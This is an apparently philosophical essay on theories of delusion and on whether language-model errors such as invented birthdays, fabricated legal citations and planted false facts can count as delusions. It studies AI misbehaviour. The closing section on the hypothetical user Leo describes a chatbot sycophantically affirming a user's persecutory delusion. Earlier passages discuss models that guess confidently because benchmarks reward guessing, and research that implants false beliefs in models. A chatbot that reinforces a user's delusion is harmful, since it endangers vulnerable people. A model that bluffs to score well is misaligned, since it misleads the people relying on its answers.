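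Gregory Currie proposes that a person with a delusion imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief. People often imagine things that contradict their beliefs, so this would explain why delusions fit badly with the rest of what patients think. On this account, a man with Capgras doesn't search for his wife because he doesn't believe she is missing. But the mistake seems unlikely to last, because, as The Brains Blog's *Imagination and delusion* argues, taking yourself to believe something tends to make you believe it. Bortolotti points out that the fear we feel at a film fades soon after it ends, while people with delusions of persecution rearrange their lives.

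Andy Egan suggests a state between belief and imagination, sometimes called "bimagination". It might guide what a patient says, as a belief would, but remain isolated from the rest of his thinking, as imaginings are. This fits the man who eats the food he says is poisoned. Noordhof objects that it is unclear what such hybrids explain. Knowing that someone bimagines his dinner is poisoned doesn't tell us whether he will eat it.

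In 2001 John Campbell doubted that a man with Capgras who says "This is not my wife" still means what we would mean by it. We would normally check whether a woman is somebody's wife by asking what she remembers about their life together, and he doesn't accept such checks. Campbell thinks that delusion starts with a disturbance in some of a person's fundamental beliefs, which would make it more like a change in Wittgenstein's hinges than an ordinary mistake. The psychiatrist G. E. Berrios goes further and calls delusions "empty speech acts" that have no meaning. LU's question counts against Berrios's view, because she wondered whether the hospital was heaven on the basis of what "dead" ordinarily means. Another young woman evidently knew what the word meant too, since she agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she did both, but she still held that she was dead.

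In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) suggests that at least some delusions are in-between cases of belief, like Ben's belief that the bridge is closed. He borrows Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps we steer by, and thinks that many patients are not steering by a single consistent map. Bortolotti objects that doctors and courts need a definite answer when they decide whether a patient is responsible for an act or can refuse treatment. Schwitzgebel replies that if the patient's state is mixed, those decisions ought to be complicated.

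The cases differ so much that one answer may not fit them all. The man with the axe clearly seems to believe his delusion, but it is hard to describe the man with the hospital food as simply a believer. Noordhof concludes that no account of delusions as something other than beliefs has succeeded yet, though he thinks a better one is possible. He distinguishes the strong claim that delusions are by their nature not beliefs from the weaker claim that some delusions are not beliefs. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because it can be true even if the man with the axe believes his delusion.

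### An odd experience and a failure to reject the explanation

According to the two-factor theory, an abnormal experience prompts the delusional idea, and a failure to evaluate the idea properly lets it persist. Researchers developed the theory mainly to explain Capgras. When most people see a familiar face, their skin conducts electricity slightly better, which is a sign of an involuntary emotional response. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but still show this response. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young predicted that people with Capgras would recognise faces but lack the response, and later studies confirmed this. Such a patient can see that the woman in front of him looks exactly like his wife, but he doesn't respond to her as he normally would, and the idea that she is an impostor would explain why.

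The main evidence for a second factor comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who also lack the response to familiar faces but don't develop the delusion. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* makes a similar point about people with tinnitus or phantom limbs, who have equally compelling experiences but easily reject bizarre explanations of them.

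Coltheart and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to form the idea of an impostor and that the fault lies in keeping it. Ryan McKay thinks the fault comes earlier. If the missing response is *k* times likelier when the woman is an impostor than when she is his wife, then

odds that she is an impostor, after the experience = odds before × *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an impostor were 1 to 100 million before the experience and that *k* is 1,000. The odds are now 1 to 100,000, so he should still be almost certain that she is his wife. But if he ignored how unlikely impostors are and started from even odds, he would end at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the impostor. McKay therefore identifies the second factor as a bias towards explanations that fit the experience, however improbable they are. He adds that if the patient was already generally reluctant to revise beliefs when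 the odd experience began, that reluctance can't explain the delusion, because it would have kept him believing that she was his wife.

Others have suggested that people with delusions jump to conclusions. In a standard test, one jar contains 80% beads of one colour and 20% of another, and a second jar has the proportions reversed. The experimenter draws beads from one jar until the participant decides which jar it is. People with delusions ask for fewer beads before deciding. Deciding early may not be much of a fault, since after two beads of the same colour there is already a 94% chance that they came from the jar with mostly that colour. A 2023 study by Sulik and colleagues found that the link between delusion-like beliefs and hasty answers became much weaker or disappeared once they removed careless participants.

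One-factor theorists, following Brendan Maher, hold that the strange experience is the only abnormality. They can say that people differ in how readily they accept odd explanations, and that those who develop delusions are within the normal range of this variation. Another theory starts from prediction errors, the mismatches between what the brain expects and what it receives. In one study, participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions while a scanner measured activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. In healthy people, this area was much more active when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. In people with delusions, the difference was smaller, as though confirmed predictions surprised them too. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that the prediction-error theory conflicts less with the two-factor theory than it seems, because the two explain delusions at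 different levels.

The usual explanation of Capgras, a missing response to familiar faces, doesn't fully account for the cases in Currell and colleagues' records. It can't explain why someone thinks impostors have replaced strangers. Twenty-five of the 34 patients also had other delusions, so a fault specific to faces was rarely the full explanation. The records gave a patient's reason for suspecting an impostor in only 13 cases. Six patients mentioned a physical difference and two a sense of unfamiliarity, though patients may not be able to identify the experience that started the idea.

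### Why an error is never enough

In these theories, a cause of a delusion counts as a factor only if it is an abnormality. One group of two-factor theorists describes the second factor as "a departure from what is normally the case". To identify a factor, we need to know what the person's perception, memory and reasoning do when they are working properly, just as we need to know whether someone is running or asleep to judge whether a pulse of 150 is abnormal.

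A false belief shows only that somebody's view doesn't match the world. A child who learns from a misprinted atlas that Barcelona is the capital of Spain has good eyesight, a good memory and a sensible trust in books. The man who won't give up Sydney reasons badly, but in the way proud people often do when they have told their brother something. Healthy dogs wait for a familiar footstep. A man with Capgras, however, has lost his normal response to his wife's face. He may still evaluate claims about football or the weather well, which makes his failure to reject the claim that an impostor has replaced her stand out.

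Some definitions locate a delusion's abnormality in its effects. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* quotes one on which a person is deluded if they hold a belief more firmly than the evidence warrants and it "jeopardises their day-to-day functioning". But harm is an unreliable guide, because losing a delusion can also cause harm. A man who has long believed that he is a famous broadcaster may become severely depressed when he learns that he has been ill. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that none of the proposed second factors shows that anything is wrong with how patients form beliefs. If so, a delusion still requires an abnormality, but in many cases the only one is in the patient's experience.

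### What delusion presupposes on each account

1. **The older DSM definition:** a false belief that a person holds firmly against proof, and a culture in which it is unusual.
2. **The DSM-5 description:** a belief, true or false, that conflicting evidence doesn't change.
3. **Bortolotti:** a belief in a modest sense, which the person endorses and which can lead to action in some circumstances, however irrational it is.
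4. **Currie:** an ability to imagine, and enough awareness of one's own mind to mistake an imagining for a belief.
5. **Egan:** a state that plays part of the role of a belief and part of the role of an imagining.
6. **Campbell:** a set of fundamental beliefs that gives the person's words their usual meaning, and a disturbance in it.
7. **Schwitzgebel:** enough of a believer's dispositions that it isn't quite right to say that the person lacks the belief.
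8. **The two-factor theory:** an abnormal experience, and a capacity for evaluating ideas that normally rejects bad explanations but has failed to reject this one.
9. **The one-factor theory:** an abnormal experience, and a capacity for forming beliefs that may be working normally.
10. **Definitions based on harm:** a belief firmer than the evidence warrants, and a daily life that it disrupts.

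## Whether a language model's errors can be delusions

All of these accounts explain delusion in terms of belief or something close to it. Anyone who thinks that language models have no beliefs therefore has a short argument against calling one deluded:

- Delusions are beliefs.
- Language models have no beliefs.
- Therefore language models have no delusions.

Juliani (2023), in *Large Language Models Don't "Hallucinate"*, rejects the word "hallucination" because a model perceives nothing. He thinks "delusion" would be a much better word if models believed what they wrote, but he sees no sense in which they do. A model that outputs "I am a dog" may only be role-playing, and when a user asks, models sometimes respond that they made something up.

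In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the philosophy blogger hilariusbookbinder cites William James's definition of a delusion as "a false opinion about a matter of fact" and concludes that AIs have delusions rather than hallucinations. A commenter replied that AIs can't have delusions either, because they have no opinions.

### False, inconsistent or meaningless

If language models have no beliefs, then "the model is deluded" is false, because being deluded requires having beliefs. People who accept this argument sometimes call the claim incoherent, but the argument doesn't show that. If someone calls your cousin a widower and your cousin has never married, that's false, but you can still understand it.

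Someone who accepts the argument but still calls a model deluded, like the user who complained about Barcelona, contradicts himself, though each of his claims makes sense on its own.

A more serious objection is that "the model is deluded" is meaningless, like "the number seven is asleep". Gilbert Ryle called such sentences category mistakes. But critics want to say that the model is not deluded, and that sentence would be meaningless too if the objection were right. We also have some idea of what would count as evidence that a model believes Barcelona is the capital of Spain, whereas nothing would count as evidence that seven is asleep.

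One can resist the argument by denying that delusions are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists authors who liken them to imaginings, desires, perceptual states or acceptances. Acceptance suits language models best, since they readily reason from a premise that a user asks them to assume. But a model that assumes Barcelona is the capital of Spain while writing a story isn't deluded. To be deluded, it would at least have to keep using the premise after the user had withdrawn it and shown it to be false.

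One could also argue that models do have beliefs. Judged by their behaviour, current chat systems have at least quasi-beliefs about familiar facts, such as the capital of Spain. This makes it possible for a model to be deluded, but it doesn't show that any model is, because most false beliefs are not delusions.

One could also give "delusion" a new meaning for software. This avoids the argument, since nobody can refute a definition, but readers could then no longer infer from the word alone that the error will resist evidence or that anything in the model has gone wrong.

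### Where confident falsehoods come from

To find out whether anything has gone wrong, we need to know why models produce falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A model trained on text learns that a date comes after "Her birthday is". If the text often mentions someone's birthday, the model also learns the specific date. If the text mentions it once or never, there is no pattern from which to learn the date, but the model has still learned that a date comes next.

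Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly,

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity.

The exact formula subtracts two further terms. Both are small for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as birthdays, provided the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once matters because it is an estimate of how much the data has missed entirely, an idea from Alan Turing. The result assumes that the training data contains no falsehoods, so real data should lead to more errors.

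A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". Post-training could teach it to do so, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

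They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% confident should expect to score

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

and would do better to decline. The peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also blames next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests for rewarding guesses. These falsehoods are not inevitable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

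Models can also be wrong about facts they get right in other contexts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time. Many of these errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

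An everyday example from the same paper is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hu and colleagues explain that the common association between short distances and walking outweighs this requirement. They designed their questions to mislead models, so the error rates don't show how often models are wrong in ordinary use.

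The tests reward models for guessing when uncertain, and following common associations usually improves prediction. Neither looks like the breakdown of a normal capacity that most theories of delusion require. Treating every wrong answer as a malfunction, on the grounds that a chat system's proper function is to answer correctly, wouldn't distinguish delusions from other errors, because even a slip in long division would count as abnormal.

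### Misinformed, guessing or indoctrinated

Some errors come straight from the training data. Suppose a model says that people use only 10% of their brains because many web pages say so. If it gives this answer consistently and uses it when writing a self-help article, there is a good case that it believes the claim. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, call such a model "simply misinformed", like a child who learns something false from a misprinted atlas. If the model gives up the claim when a user quotes a neurology textbook, its belief also isn't fixed in the way a delusion is.

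The three different birthdays DeepSeek gave are much further from delusion. Answers that vary like this show no belief in the model as a whole, and at most a short-lived one in a single instance. A delusion requires a conviction that withstands evidence, and the model was most likely guessing.

The false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted are better candidates for delusions, because the model acted on them and usually kept asserting them when challenged. This is close to DSM-5's description of a delusion. One planted fact, that cakes bake at 450°F, also meets much of the older definition, because almost everyone else believes they bake at about 350°F.

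However, the model had been trained on thousands of documents that supported the claim. A person who grew up with nothing but forged cookbooks would be misled rather than deluded. The model's earlier training must have included the correct temperature, though, and the model often kept to the false one even after Slocum and colleagues told it that its recent training had been misleading. A person who learned that his cookbooks were forged and still wouldn't reconsider would begin to look deluded. But the model had only a user's word that its training had been misleading, and what users tell models can be false.

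A better test would compare the planted fact with an ordinary mistake that the model holds equally firmly. The experimenter would give equally good evidence against each, such as measurements from several bakeries, and record how far the model's confidence fell. If it fell much less for the planted fact, something would be weakening the model's response to evidence against that fact in particular. That would resemble the second factor in the two-factor theory.

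### An answer that becomes its own evidence

An invented citation can look more like a delusion when the model's later answers support it. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

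This resembles a delusion less than it seems to, because Schwartz gave ChatGPT no evidence that the case didn't exist. If he had pasted in an empty Westlaw search result and ChatGPT had still insisted the case was real, it would have behaved more like a patient with a delusion.

Invented citations also seem to have a different cause from invented birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pre-training to produce false versions of facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to publications. So the lack of a pattern to learn doesn't fully explain why models invent citations, and it doesn't explain why a model would defend an invented one.

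A possible explanation of the defence comes from a technical use of "delusion" that is older than ChatGPT. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a system that learns by watching an expert and then has to act for itself. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An observer who sees the expert open box 1 can therefore be certain that the prize is in it:

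P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1.

Now the system has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and happens to pick box 1. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have become equally certain of box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the system takes its own action as evidence about the world. The correct calculation marks the choice as the system's own, usually with the word "do":

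P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½.

They compare this correction to how the brain keeps a copy of its commands to the muscles, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

The same mistake could explain ChatGPT's answer to Schwartz. A lawyer's citation is good evidence that a case exists, but a citation the model invented is no evidence at all. If the model continues the transcript as though a lawyer had written the earlier part, it will confirm that the case is real. Nobody has shown that this happened in Schwartz's conversation, and ChatGPT may instead have learned to reassure its users.

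Self-delusion in this sense doesn't require a fixed conviction. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary fast-food AI that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says no, it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers. The system accepts corrections but doesn't retain them, whereas a patient with a delusion rejects them. *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a philosophical paper on the same phenomenon, calls these errors "auto-suggestive delusions" and distinguishes them from other unfaithful output because the model induces them itself.

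### More confident than the average correct answer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, define a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers to a set of questions. They class other wrong answers as ordinary hallucinations. They estimated confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens, from how often the model gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly, and from the confidence it stated when asked.

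One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 59.9% of the questions in a trivia collection called TriviaQA correctly and 39.8% incorrectly. That is about 398 errors in 1,000 questions. Judged by token probability, 20.8% of the errors were delusions:

398 × 0.208 ≈ 83.

Judged by the confidence that the model stated together with its answer, 77.8% were:

398 × 0.778 ≈ 310.

At least 227 errors were therefore delusions by stated confidence but not by token probability, probably because the model's stated confidence was high for almost every answer. Suppose its stated confidence is 95% for four fifths of its correct answers and 80% for the rest. The average for these correct answers is 92%, so every wrong answer with a stated confidence of 95% is a delusion.

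The threshold is also lower than the word "delusion" suggests. Xu and colleagues describe the confidence as abnormally high, but many correct answers are above the average too, often about half of them. Even a model whose confidence is exactly right will have delusions by this definition. Imagine 1,000 questions, where the model is 90% confident about half of its answers and 50% confident about the other half, and is right exactly that often:

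| Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 |

The model's average confidence in a correct answer is (450 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5)/700 ≈ 0.76. It made 50 errors with a confidence of 0.9, which is above this average, so a sixth of its errors count as delusions even though its confidence matches its accuracy. The threshold also depends on the other questions in the set. Harder questions may lower the average, so an error can become a delusion without any change in the model.

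The threshold is still useful because it picks out errors that nobody could catch by looking for signs of doubt, and it helps predict what a model will do. Xu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I don't know" if it had any doubt. It declined to answer 51.6% of the questions on which it had previously made an ordinary error, and 23.5% of those on which it had produced a delusion. They also trained the model on examples that included refusals. When a tenth of the examples were refusals, it declined 43.9% of the ordinary-error questions and 21.7% of the delusion questions. When nine tenths were refusals, it declined almost all of both (99.1% and 96.2%).

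Xu and colleagues also showed models their earlier answers and asked them to reflect on whether the answers were accurate. The models were more likely to stand by delusions than by other errors. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger internal belief, and it does support the idea that the measured confidence affects behaviour. But we'd expect a model to stand by answers it is confident in, whether they are true or false. Showing that delusions are special would require evidence that they are harder to give up than correct answers with the same confidence.

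The reflection test also gave the models no evidence that they were wrong, so it can't show that delusions resist evidence. A test with retrieved documents suggests that they don't. When Xu and colleagues added 20 relevant passages to each question, Qwen2.5-7B's delusions fell by 68%, from about 83 to 27 per 1,000 questions, and its ordinary errors fell by 69%. The model received the passages before answering, so the test didn't measure whether it would keep an earlier answer despite contrary evidence. Still, neither test suggests the resistance to evidence that is central to delusion in people.

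Their experiments suggest that misinformation is a cause of these delusions. They trained models on questions about made-up entities and mixed in wrong answers. Delusions increased more when the wrong answers to a question agreed than when they varied. A person who hears the same false answer from everyone will also become confident in it, for ordinary reasons.

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The problems with the definition do not depend on which models were tested.

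### What the other labels assume

Many people who reject "delusion" prefer another term from medicine. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue for "confabulation" because, in their view, it doesn't suggest that a model perceives things and is conscious, as "hallucination" does. Hilariusbookbinder also prefers "confabulation", and compares models to William Thompson, a severely amnesic patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Within moments, Thompson mistook Sacks for a customer at his old deli counter, then for a friend, then for the butcher next door.

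The comparison with DeepSeek's three birthdays is apt because Thompson and DeepSeek both gave a fluent series of wrong answers when they lacked information. But Thompson believed each answer when he gave it, as people who confabulate typically do. Someone who rejects "delusion" because models have no beliefs should therefore also reject "confabulation" in its clinical sense, contrary to Juliani's claim that the term avoids any connotation of belief.

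In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues gave "confabulation" a narrower technical meaning. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* that a confabulation in this sense is an output that is both incorrect and arbitrary, meaning that it changes for irrelevant reasons, such as the random numbers used in sampling. The three birthdays are confabulations on this definition, but a falsehood that the model repeats every time is not. Applying the definition requires no view about beliefs. Xia and colleagues use "delusion" in another sense, for large, implausible errors in AI-generated medical images, such as an extra organ.

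Other critics prefer the term "bullshit". In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this distinction to language models in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They define hard bullshit as involving an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, while soft bullshit requires no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

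Bullshit can be orderly, as when a student bluffs his way through an exam essay, which answers Hilariusbookbinder's objection that a model's output is too orderly to be bullshit. Kalai and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why models guess. A better objection is that a model's output often depends on what is true. Post-training rewards correct answers, and a model that says "Madrid" because it has stored Spain's capital isn't indifferent to the truth as a bluffing student is. The label "bullshit" therefore suits a model's guesses much better than its output as a whole. *On Large Language Models' Delirium (with Hume and Foucault)* (Crooked Timber, 2023) instead rejects the label because ChatGPT is designed to give helpful and informative answers, and proposes that models are always on the verge of something functionally equivalent to delirium.

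In *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (United Nations University, 2025), Tshilidzi Marwala wants to avoid psychiatric language because it shifts blame from developers to the machine. He suggests "data-driven fabrication", "factual inconsistency" and "model confabulation", though "confabulation" is itself a psychiatric term. "Fabrication" fits an invented court case well, but in ordinary use it often implies an intention to deceive.

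| Label | What it assumes | Errors it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, in medicine | Perception | None in a text-only model |
| Hallucination, in AI | False or unsupported output | Any |
| Confabulation, in medicine | Something like memory, and a speaker who takes the account to be true | Inventions that fill a gap, if models have beliefs |
| Confabulation, for Farquhar and colleagues | A wrong answer that varies for irrelevant reasons | The three birthdays |
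| Bullshit | A speaker indifferent to truth | Guesses that tests reward |
| Fabrication | Made-up content, and often an intention to deceive | The invented court case |
| Delusion, in psychiatry | A conviction that resists evidence and, on most theories, an abnormality | Possibly some planted facts |
| Delusion, for Xu and colleagues | Confidence above a threshold | Errors without signs of doubt |
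| Self-delusion, for Ortega and colleagues | Treating one's own output as evidence | Possibly the defence of an invented citation |
| Error | A standard of correctness | Any |

In a June 2026 comparison of AI errors with human psychopathology, De Boer and colleagues think "hallucination" suits speech recognition better than chat, because a system such as Whisper turns sound into text and sometimes adds words when the recording is silent or unclear. People who hear voices are also more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. For chatbots they prefer "confabulation", but they say the similarity is in observable behaviour and stress that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

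One of their examples even counts against a psychiatric reading. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and language models may confidently answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Healthy people often make this mistake, so a model that makes it doesn't resemble a psychiatric patient any more than it resembles a healthy person.

The word "error" assumes the least, but it doesn't distinguish a guess from a falsehood the model repeats consistently, and the two need different remedies. A short description such as "a wrong date that changes every time" makes this distinction without taking a position on whether the model believes or remembers anything.

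### Agreeing with a deluded user

The label is hardest to choose when a person really has a delusion and a chatbot supports it. Suppose Leo is convinced that his neighbours threaten him in code by the way they put out their bins. He talks about it with a chatbot every evening for two months. The chatbot keeps notes from one conversation to the next, praises his careful observations and agrees that he is in danger.

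*Folie à 1* treats cases in which a language model causes a delusion as a variant of *folie à deux*, or induced delusion, in which one person's delusion passes to another. The second person is typically a close relative, who often gives up the delusion when doctors separate the two. Leo had his delusion first, so the chatbot would be in the second person's position.

Starting a new conversation without the notes separates the chatbot from Leo, and it will probably reply that the position of a bin is poor evidence of a threat. This doesn't prove that the chatbot never shared the delusion, since human relatives often recover after separation too, and we still say that they shared it. The new instance also took no part in the earlier conversations with Leo, so if anything shared his delusion, it was an earlier instance or the larger system that includes the notes.

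The chatbot's behaviour before the separation is more informative. A wife who shares her husband's delusion will keep the curtains closed while he is out. A similar test for the chatbot would be to give the same instance, with its full history, a task that isn't meant to please Leo, such as writing a confidential summary for his doctor. If the chatbot writes that nothing supports Leo's fears, it was only repeating them. If it warns the doctor about the neighbours and draws conclusions that Leo never suggested, there is some reason to think that this instance believes him.

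Another test would be for Leo to tell the chatbot that he now thinks he imagined it all. His change of mind is some evidence, so a believer might well reconsider. But if the chatbot agrees at once, and agrees again when he changes back an hour later, its agreement depends on Leo's opinion and not on the bins. That would be sycophancy rather than delusion, because the chatbot would have no stable conviction.

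Even if an instance believed Leo, it wouldn't necessarily be deluded. Its only information about the neighbours comes from him, and people often believe what someone tells them every evening for two months. On most accounts, the belief would be a delusion only if it persisted despite good evidence against it, such as a collection timetable that explains where every bin stood, and persisted because of a fault in how the system weighed that evidence.

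Leo can be harmed whichever of these is true. *Delusion Is Not a Bug* argues that language models generate coherence rather than evaluate truth, and that they become part of the conditions under which beliefs form when they talk to people looking for orientation. If the chatbot would have agreed with Leo whether or not his neighbours were threatening him, its agreement is no evidence that they are. He may still mistake it for an independent second opinion and become more certain.
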